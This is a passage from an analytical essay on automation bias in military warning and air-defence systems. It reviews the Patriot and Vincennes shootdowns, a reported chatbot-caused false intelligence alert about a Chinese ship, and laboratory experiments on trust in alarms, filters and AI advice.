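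It is harder to say whether the Patriot crew also showed automation bias. They did make a check, by sending an IFF signal, but the software already counted the lack of a reply as a reason to classify a track as a missile. The missile symbol and the lack of a reply would have looked like two separate reasons to fire, although they rested mostly on the same evidence. A controller with a wider view of the airspace could have given the crew separate evidence, and the inquiry thought that such a view would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Their own screen may also have shown that the Tornado was flying as a pair with another aircraft. The Cove questions how a system that took account of the pair could still have classified one of the aircraft as a missile, but it is unclear whether the crew noticed the pair.

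This weakens the case for a commission error. The crew acted on a wrong output, but they had little information that contradicted it and about a minute to look for more.

There is better evidence that the Army encouraged such errors. The RAF inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. Kahn and colleagues add that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default, and that critics described the training as "rote drills". In some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher's conclusion that such a system, with badly trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated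 system". Faulty equipment and time pressure were also present in these field cases, so only experiments can show how much automation itself contributed to the errors.

US Central Command's investigation was less critical of the Patriot system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that investigators blamed the Tornado's IFF for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The two findings are compatible, since a crew can follow rules that allow too much trust in a label. The British inquiry's criticism of the Americans is more credible because the inquiry also criticised the British side for the faulty IFF and for misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without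 it.

The proposed remedies followed the same division. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These changes would remove errors at the source without slowing a Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control over the battery through new software, displays and training. This would help in a war like the one in 2003, with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. But the board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design, and it expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Those crews would need to question some labels while acting immediately on others.

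### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a Navy radar and weapons system that tracks aircraft and missiles. During the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

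The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew seem to have mistaken an airliner for an attacker because they expected one, much as headquarters in Hawaii in 1941 expected friendly aircraft and mistook Japanese attackers for them.

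The Vincennes shootdown is the strongest field case for giving software a larger role in classification. A computer can tell whether an aircraft is climbing by subtracting one altitude reading from the next, and neither gunfire nor a warning from intelligence affects the result. If the software had been able to stop the crew from firing at a climbing aircraft that it had classified as an airliner, the passengers would probably have lived.

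The argument applies more generally, because an operator can also spoil correct labels. Let m again be the software's error rate, this time for all tracks, c the operator's chance of correcting an error, and d the share of correct labels that he wrongly overrides. He reduces the total number of errors only if

(1 − m)d < mc

Suppose the software misclassifies ten of 1,000 tracks and the operator corrects nine of them. He reduces the number of errors only if he spoils fewer than nine of the other 990 labels, so d, the share of correct labels he spoils, must be below about 0.9 per cent. If better software misclassifies only one track in 1,000, the limit falls to 0.09 per cent. An operator who made the older software more accurate could therefore make the newer software less accurate, even if he performs as well as before. Stress probably raises d and lowers c, the share of errors he corrects.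 However, the formula counts all errors equally, and an operator who adds errors overall may still be worth having if he prevents the worst ones. We also cannot estimate the usual size of d from the shooting down of one airliner.

It is also unclear what the software showed. When Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "identified" the aircraft as civilian, they could mean that it displayed a label saying so, or only that it held data someone could have used to work this out. The official inquiry is usually said to have found that the ship's system held the correct data and the crew misread them. If so, the crew lacked a clear label. If they already had one and overlooked it, more labels would have done little good unless the software could also block the shot.

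Critics have blamed the ship's displays for making the mistake easy. Altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, with nothing to show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings from memory during a battle. On this view, the crew needed to see the word "climbing" next to the track and could have kept all their authority. The software could also have warned them when their spoken reports contradicted its data, if someone had entered those reports into the system.

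Letting software block the shot would create a different danger. A hostile pilot who knew that the ship could not fire at anything resembling an airliner would have a good reason to imitate one, and he could do so by transmitting a civilian signal and climbing before he attacked. A warning that the crew could override would give him less of an advantage, but a crew under attack might override it without reading it.

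Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. That goes further than the evidence, because misreading a number is not the same as rejecting the machine that displayed it. The shootdown would be an example of algorithm aversion only if the crew had understood the correct reading and preferred their own judgment.

### How the Army and Navy divided the work

Kahn and colleagues chose these two systems because they can do nearly the same things. With either, a person or the software can identify each track. The software can also select threatening targets and leave the firing to a person, or fire by itself unless a person stops it. The Army and Navy used these options differently.

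| | Army crews with Patriot | Navy crews with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Left to the software in the default mode | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Firing | Automatic by default, under guidance from 2002 | Training and doctrine prefer a human decision |
| Training | Fast reactions and trust in the system | Equipment may fail, and the sailor is responsible |
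| Error in the fatal cases | Crews accepted wrong labels | The crew misread correct data |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules and training, and that neither service's approach prevents every accident. The first conclusion is plausible, and the Patriot inquiries support it. But the comparison between the services is not controlled. Patriot crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile, which is a good reason to prefer the automatic mode however much one trusts human judgment. Three fatal shootdowns are also too few to compare accident rates, especially when we don't know how many tracks each service's crews handled.

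The dates weaken the comparison further. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues cite is from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The Navy may have written parts of it in response, so it is poor evidence of what the crew had learned by 1988.

The manual's advice is also less cautious than the table suggests. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to send friendly aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If there is no time for that, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew in Kuwait who followed this advice could well have fired too, because they would have had a minute to decide about a Tornado that was descending towards them and not replying. Training people to doubt their equipment does not settle what they should do when they cannot resolve the doubt.

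The Navy also has a false-alarm filter in the strict sense, a set of Aegis rules called Drop-Track that automatically removes tracks from an operator's display if they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as clutter caused by weather. So although the Navy prefers humans to make decisions about firing, it lets software decide to hide some tracks from them. This is sensible if the criteria are narrow. But if a real aircraft met them, it would disappear from the display, and the operator's training in scepticism would not help. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how often that happens.

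Telling crews to trust the software less would have been good advice in Kuwait but might have been bad advice on the Vincennes. A link to a controller with a wider air picture would have helped the Patriot crew, and a display showing whether the aircraft was climbing would have helped the ship's crew. Either would have let people check a specific belief in seconds, however much they trusted the software in general.

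### The Chinese ship

A more recent case involves a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article of 18 September, that a false report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

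Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retell in detail CNN's account of an incident that, according to one of its sources, "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it and discovered the mistake.

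CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon has its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used it. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may not matter much.

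The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told the Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The official neither confirmed nor denied the story, which still rests on CNN's anonymous sources, four of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. The many other articles about the story repeat CNN's reporting and are not separate evidence.

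Calling the case automation bias is an inference, and a stronger one for the analyst than for the officials. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without reading the manifest and the intercepted messages, which would be a commission error, or may have read them and found the answer convincing. Some pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a person working without a chatbot could have made the same mistake.

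The officials who prepared the operation apparently did not know that the conclusion came from a machine. They treated the document as ordinary intelligence, trusting a colleague and a familiar format. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made the chatbot's answer look like an analyst's finding. A Patriot crew at least knew that the symbol on the screen came from software. DIU's demand that each alert show the origin of its data would help here, if that information stayed attached when someone copied the alert into a report.

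Time pressure explains this error less convincingly than it did the ones in Kuwait. A cargo ship moves slowly, and the military had time to circulate a report and plan an operation before anyone checked the report. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for checking their output. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to spread AI through the department. According to Ynetnews, the strategy would make AI available to about three million people.

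In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning, particularly for high-risk uses such as nuclear operations. Their forecast may still hold for the control of nuclear weapons, but it fits less well with the use of a chatbot to decide whether a foreign ship is carrying nuclear weapons parts.

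The chatbot raised a false alarm, whereas a filter is supposed to remove one. Both tasks differ from choosing targets, for which the US military used AI on a large scale in Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and Israel did so in Gaza. Nobody has said publicly why the officials took a second look, which would be the most useful detail for a false-alarm filter. If they always examine the evidence behind a report before boarding a foreign ship, the check worked as intended, though late, and would probably catch a similar mistake again. If one of them just happened to notice something odd, a similar mistake might get through next time.

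## Laboratory experiments on people who work with alerts

Experimenters can separate the effect of automation from other causes of error, whereas the Patriot shootdowns cannot show how much the software's labels contributed to the crews' errors. Experimenters give two groups the same task but give only one group an automated aid, decide in advance when the aid will be wrong, and count how many people notice. Most participants have been students who risked at most a smaller payment, so the numbers below are at best a rough guide to how a missile-warning crew would behave.

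### A cockpit task with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on omission and commission errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises it, and Skitka's report to NASA details what is apparently the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flight trials of about eight minutes on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced each event and the action to take. The experimenters told these students that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

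The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the correct information, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. So c, the chance that a person corrects the software's mistake, was about 0.35 for wrong instructions and 0.59 for unannounced events.

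Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The next table gives the average number of events they handled correctly. The figures for the wrong instructions are calculated from the other averages.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
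| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The wrong instructions apparently told students to respond to things that were not happening. If so, there were 94 real events, and the aid cut the number that students handled wrongly from about 16 to about seven, but led them to make about four needless responses. An aid with a low c can therefore still be worth using, because it may prevent more mistakes than its users fail to correct. A false-alarm filter is harder to justify, because it adds misses of its own and can make up for them only if it helps the crew to recognise more of the real threats it lets through.

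On average, the students thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so overrating the aid was not why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), and students who thought it was often wrong followed fewer (−0.44). These correlations do not establish cause. For example, students who caught several wrong instructions would naturally report afterwards that the aid was often wrong.

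Professional pilots have made the same kind of error. According to Aviation Today, pilots in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down because of the message alone, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Operators' reports are therefore poor evidence that they checked a label.

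### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means getting on with other work while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, the researcher who drew this distinction, reasoned that false alarms should reduce compliance by giving people a reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, while misses should reduce reliance by giving them a reason to doubt its silence.

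Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent. Thirty-two students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

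Misses caused only the harm that Meyer's reasoning predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. When it was silent, they kept checking the gauge, and they accepted its silence in only 5 per cent of the cases where it had missed a failure.

False alarms reduced both kinds of dependence. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm. While their alarm was silent, they also tracked the target less well than the group with the perfect alarm. They were evidently looking at the gauge during those periods, although they had no reason to, since their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

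In that experiment each faulty alarm made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used warnings that made both. Sixty students had two seconds to find the digit 3 in a blurred grid of numbers, after a red light had warned of a 3 or a green light had indicated that there was none. The experimenters measured dependence by comparing how readily each student reported a 3 with the light and without it. Raising the green light's accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent did not change how far students followed the red light, but the red light's accuracy did affect how far they trusted the green one. In two groups the green light was right 90 per cent of the time. Students relied on it in the group where 95 per cent of red lights were right, but showed no reliance on it in the group where only 75 per cent were.

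Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their participants trusted a green light that was usually right even when most of the red ones were false. The disagreement may arise because Manzey and colleagues varied the share of true alarms by changing how often real faults occurred. The groups with the most false alarms therefore also had the most accurate green lights, which were correct up to 98 per cent of the time, and this accuracy could have hidden any distrust the false alarms caused. Wiczorek and colleagues held the accuracy of the green light constant, which makes theirs the better test, although it rests on only 30 students in the two relevant groups.

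If Dixon and Wiczorek are right, a false-alarm filter changes both kinds of dependence. With fewer false alarms, crews should respond faster and more often to the alarms that remain, which is the main benefit designers hope for. But crews should also come to trust silence more, even though the filter makes silence slightly less trustworthy. Before the filter, a quiet screen meant that the sensors and tracking software had found nothing. Afterwards, it can also mean that the filter rejected what they found. An operator who used to glance at the raw sensor display out of general distrust might have spotted a rejected launch there, but he has less reason to look when there are fewer false alarms.

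### When most alarms are false

The cry-wolf effect is the main risk of having no filter. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered all of the alarms or none.

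Matching is an odd strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 per cent of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right decision in 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent of cases, while a person who ignores them all is right in 75 per cent. But matching catches a quarter of the real events, so it may be a compromise between making correct decisions and responding to emergencies.

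Manzey and colleagues studied a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way of checking an alarm. They eventually answered only about 16 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, but nearly all when 70 or 90 per cent were true. All-or-none strategies were much more common than Bliss and colleagues had found. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and three answered practically all.

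Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to earn points in this game, because a missed fault lost as many points as a needless response. In missile warning, a miss would do far more harm. If it did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless response, a crew should answer even if only one alarm in 900 was true. The students' behaviour shows how quickly people stop answering alarms when a miss is penalised no more than a needless response. It is therefore not evidence that officers would ignore missile alarms.

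In the second experiment, 80 students could open a window and check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even where nine alarms in ten were false, the students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. But checking reduced their work on the other task, completing orders for chemicals. Where half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and students still checked most alarms. A fourth added another task, and the extra workload affected how well being able to check alarms protected people from the cry-wolf effect.

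These results support giving crews quick access to the evidence behind an alarm. They also suggest that the Space Force's filter may do little to reduce the cry-wolf effect, since only about one in 240 of the remaining tracks would be real. In the worst alarm system in Manzey's experiments, one alarm in ten was true, and the filter would have to remove more than 99 per cent of false tracks to match even that rate. It might still reduce crews' workload by giving them more time to check each remaining track, but that would not increase their trust in the alarms.

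The effect is less clear in studies of drivers. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored the warnings whether the system was fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference. Drivers can often see the hazard for themselves, so they may need the warning less than someone in a windowless command post does.

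### When targets are rare

People also overlook targets when they have to search for them. In experiments with X-ray images of luggage and with medical images, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. This can happen because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

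The second change follows from the mathematics of good decisions. Let p be the share of images that contain a target. A person who wants the lowest total cost should report a target only if what he sees is more probable with a target than without one by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both errors are equally bad and half of all bags contain a weapon, this factor is 1. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, it is 99. If a suspicious shape is 20 times as likely in a bag with a weapon as in one without, the screener should report it in the first case and pass it in the second. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as at an airport or a warning centre, the second part of the formula should bring the factor down again. People may adjust to how rarely they see a threat in their daily work, but not enough to the severity of a disaster they have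 never seen.

When a filter removes false tracks, real ones make up a larger share of those the crew examines. If it removes 80 per cent of false tracks, the first part of the formula falls to about a fifth, so a crew should need only a fifth as much evidence to report a launch. Real threats are even rarer among the tracks the filter rejects than in the unfiltered stream, so people who review the rejected tracks are working in the conditions under which searchers miss the most.

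*The message matters* reports four experiments on rare cancers, in which participants were in a similar position to an operator who reads a "false alarm" label. A computer advised them whether to recall the patient for further examination. They missed more cancers after a "no recall" message than after a "recall" message. Some of this difference may have arisen because "recall" messages helped participants find cancers, not because "no recall" messages made them careless. Calling a cancer "likely" instead of "present" made no clear difference to the number of misses, which suggests that labelling an alarm "probably false" instead of "false" may not keep operators more alert.

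Since people without a filter miss real threats too, a filter can reduce total misses even if nobody corrects its mistakes. Suppose that a crew without a filter dismisses 100 of 1,000 real threats because real ones are so rare. A filter mislabels ten of the 1,000 as false alarms, and the crew recovers only one of them. If the crew now dismisses 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50, total misses fall from 100 to 59. On these invented figures, the filter reduces total misses as long as the crew dismisses less than about 9.2 per cent of the correctly labelled threats. Nobody has published the real rates for missile-warning crews, so it is unknown whether a filter would reduce their total misses.

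### Why a better aid can get less checking

An operator who seldom sees an aid make a mistake has little reason to keep checking it, and the experiments offer some evidence that people check more reliable aids less. The miss-prone alarm in Dixon's experiment missed 80 per cent of failures, and students took the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing had failed in only 5 per cent of those cases. Skitka's aid failed to announce about 6 per cent of events, and students missed 41 per cent of those. The tasks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is in the expected direction.

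Manzey and colleagues varied the quality of the alarms within one task. In their second experiment, students checked alarms about equally often whether 10 or 70 per cent were true. At 90 per cent, they checked far less and responded to most alarms immediately. As a result, they decided correctly on 98 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, but on only 87 per cent when 90 per cent were. Students often responded without checking when an alarm had a 10 per cent chance of being false, but hardly ever dismissed one without checking when it had a 10 per cent chance of being true, although both errors carried the same penalty. This is encouraging for a filter that displays its rejects, because people seem more reluctant to dismiss a possible danger than to respond to one that isn't there, but it is less encouraging if the chance that a rejected track is real is one in 27,000 rather than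 one in ten.

People can also accept an aid uncritically because it is easy to use. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room of 48 objects through a headset that overlaid computer images on the real scene. In some searches the headset gave no aid, and in others it showed an arrow pointing at the target, a small map marking its place, or a picture of it. For half the participants, the aid indicated the wrong object in 17 per cent of trials. The arrow and the map helped people more than the picture did, but the most effective aid was also the one they most often followed to the wrong object without looking carefully. An arrow lets the searcher skip the comparison of objects that a picture requires. A one-word label on a missile track may likewise let an operator skip the comparison that a display of the track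 beside earlier launches would require.

However, several results show that people do not always trust good aids too much. The students in Wiczorek's experiment, who could see both the grids and the lights, would have been better at telling grids with a 3 from grids without one if they had simply copied the lights. This was true even when 95 per cent of red or green lights were right. The students gave the lights too little weight, which has the same effect as algorithm aversion, whatever the cause. They had to look at every grid and had little else to do, whereas the students in the cockpit task were busy with a joystick and could leave another job to the aid.

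### Time pressure and checks that are hard to make

Researchers have studied doctors to learn how experts respond to software advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work before reporting a new experiment. It cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which faulty software advice overturned a correct judgment in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, depending on the study. It also attributes to Lyell and Coiera a pooled estimate that faulty advice makes a wrong clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. If this is a relative increase, as such estimates usually are, an error rate of 20 per cent would rise to about 25 per cent.

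Most studies had linked automation bias to multitasking, but researchers have also found it in people with a single task. Lyell and colleagues therefore suggested that the difficulty of verifying the automation's output may itself be a cause. Manzey's third experiment gives this idea little support, because lengthening the check from 8 to 14 seconds hardly reduced checking. But the longer check was still simple and always gave the right answer. A missile-warning officer faces a different kind of difficulty, because they may have to compare two ambiguous signals and still be unsure afterward.

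In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 specialists, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with the help of a machine-learning program. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The experimenters counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

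Of the 560 judgments made with the program, 67 crossed the line that decides a patient's treatment, moving from the expert's earlier side to the program's. The program was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice spoiled about 7 per cent of all judgments. On this measure the program did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

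The 7 per cent is a share of all judgments, so it does not measure how often experts gave in to wrong advice. To estimate c, we need to divide the 38 changes by the number of cases in which the expert had been right and the program was wrong. If there were 100 such cases, the experts gave in 38 per cent of the time, but if there were 300, the rate was only 13 per cent. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without the program. Experts often disagree with their own earlier estimates, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

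Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 under the time limit and 19 without it. The spoiled estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be partly chance. There is firmer evidence that, across all the images, the experts gave more weight to the program's estimate under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the program less. Experts who felt confident while using it relied on it more, so a crew's confidence in a filtered picture is not a sign that its members have checked it.

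Earlier experiments on time pressure also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which it made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. The effect may depend on whether following the advice is quicker than ignoring it, as it would be with a label that an operator can take in at a glance but not with advice that he has to read and interpret. If so, the filters best suited to the first three minutes of a missile warning are also the ones whose mistakes operators are most likely to accept.

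### What reduces the errors

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students who did the same cockpit task alone or in pairs. Some received the normal training, which taught them that they could check the aid's instructions. Others learned that they must check them, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

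Only the lesson about the errors made a difference. Students who had it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training, which raises c from 0.36 to 0.57. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, while an omission gives no signal that a check is due. A filter that discards warnings unseen produces omission errors too.

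Surprisingly, pairs of students in this experiment did no better than students working alone. Students missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time. The pairs may have done no better because the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so was not watching full-time. Aviation Today gives another possible reason, which is that people tend to make less effort when they share a task. A second officer who reads the same label on the same screen may therefore add little, unless he has a separate duty to examine the raw data.

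The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This could mean that feeling responsible improves checking, or only that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more. An air force could more easily select such people than instill the feeling by threatening an inquiry.

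People can also make their own judgment before they see the computer's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of presenting a computer's marks on medical images. In the "confirm" mode, as its name suggests, participants seem to have searched the image first and then used the marks to confirm or change their answer. They missed 21 per cent of cancers in this mode, compared with 32 per cent in an "interactive" mode, and raised no more false alarms. These figures come from separate experiments with different participants, but the confirm mode also led to fewer misses than automatic marks within a single experiment, which makes its advantage more credible.

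| Measure | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the two errors | Students (Skitka) | A third fewer commission errors, no change in omission errors |
| Ordering them to check, or displaying "Verify" | Students (Skitka) | No reliable change |
| Adding a second crew member | Students (Skitka) | No reliable change |
| Making people accountable | Pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | No significant change |
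| Giving quick access to reliable data | Students (Manzey and colleagues) | Cry-wolf effect nearly gone, less other work done |
| "Confirm" mode | Searchers for rare cancers | 21% of cancers missed, compared with 32% in "interactive" mode |

Telling people about failures differs from letting them experience some. The students in Dixon's experiment had 20 practice trials and saw after each one whether they had been right. Those with the miss-prone alarm became very good at catching its misses, but they kept encountering failures throughout the experiment. A warning crew that saw ten staged failures in training and then none for two years might lose the habit of looking for them. Supervisors could maintain the habit by inserting known real launches, wrongly labelled as false, into the crew's normal work, and would also learn the value of c. They would have to keep these staged warnings strictly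 separate from the live ones sent to other command posts, as the 1979 incident with test data showed.

Judging first protects people from the filter's influence only on warnings that they examine unaided, so a crew would have to judge all 6,500 tracks a month to be fully protected, and the filter would save them no work. Supervisors could instead hide the filter's label on a random sample of tracks. If they hid it on one in 20, the crew would judge about 325 tracks a month without help, enough to keep in practice and to reveal a general drift towards copying the filter. But with only about five real events a month, the sample would include a real event about once every four months, and would almost never include one that the filter had mislabelled.

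## Experiments with cadets, the public and a simulated nuclear warning

Unlike the experiments with gauges, factory alarms and tissue images, three other studies gave people military decisions to make. In two, participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and in the third they had to decide whether to attack North Korea before it could launch a nuclear missile. The researchers told participants that an AI system was advising them, made some of its advice wrong, and counted how many people followed it.

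### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The preprint came out in June 2023, and *International Studies Quarterly* later published the study (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024).

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. In ten further rounds they had only seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. In about one round in nine they received no recommendation, and their first answer stood. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested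 and trained or still in testing.

The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so about half were wrong, even when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Participants could hardly have discovered this, because they apparently got no feedback after the practice rounds.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They combined each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience of using it into an index, and estimated how likely people were to switch answers after the algorithm advised them.

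| Measure of AI background | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background rely on it about as much as they should.

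The switching rates alone do not establish this. People with the most AI background switched less often than beginners, at 16 per cent against 20 per cent, so if the beginners' rate shows aversion to AI, it is hard to see why the lower rate shows the right amount of trust. The results of the switches are better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. So the more experienced people seem to have chosen better when to follow the advice, although they may also have been more careful in general.

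The upper end of the curve is uncertain because few participants scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1. The raw averages also rise and then fall, so the peak is probably real, but the figure of 16 per cent depends heavily on the shape of curve Horowitz and Kahn chose to fit.

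Much of the switching was probably not bias. During practice, participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and may gain if the adviser is well tested. Participants seem to have understood this, since those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

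### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

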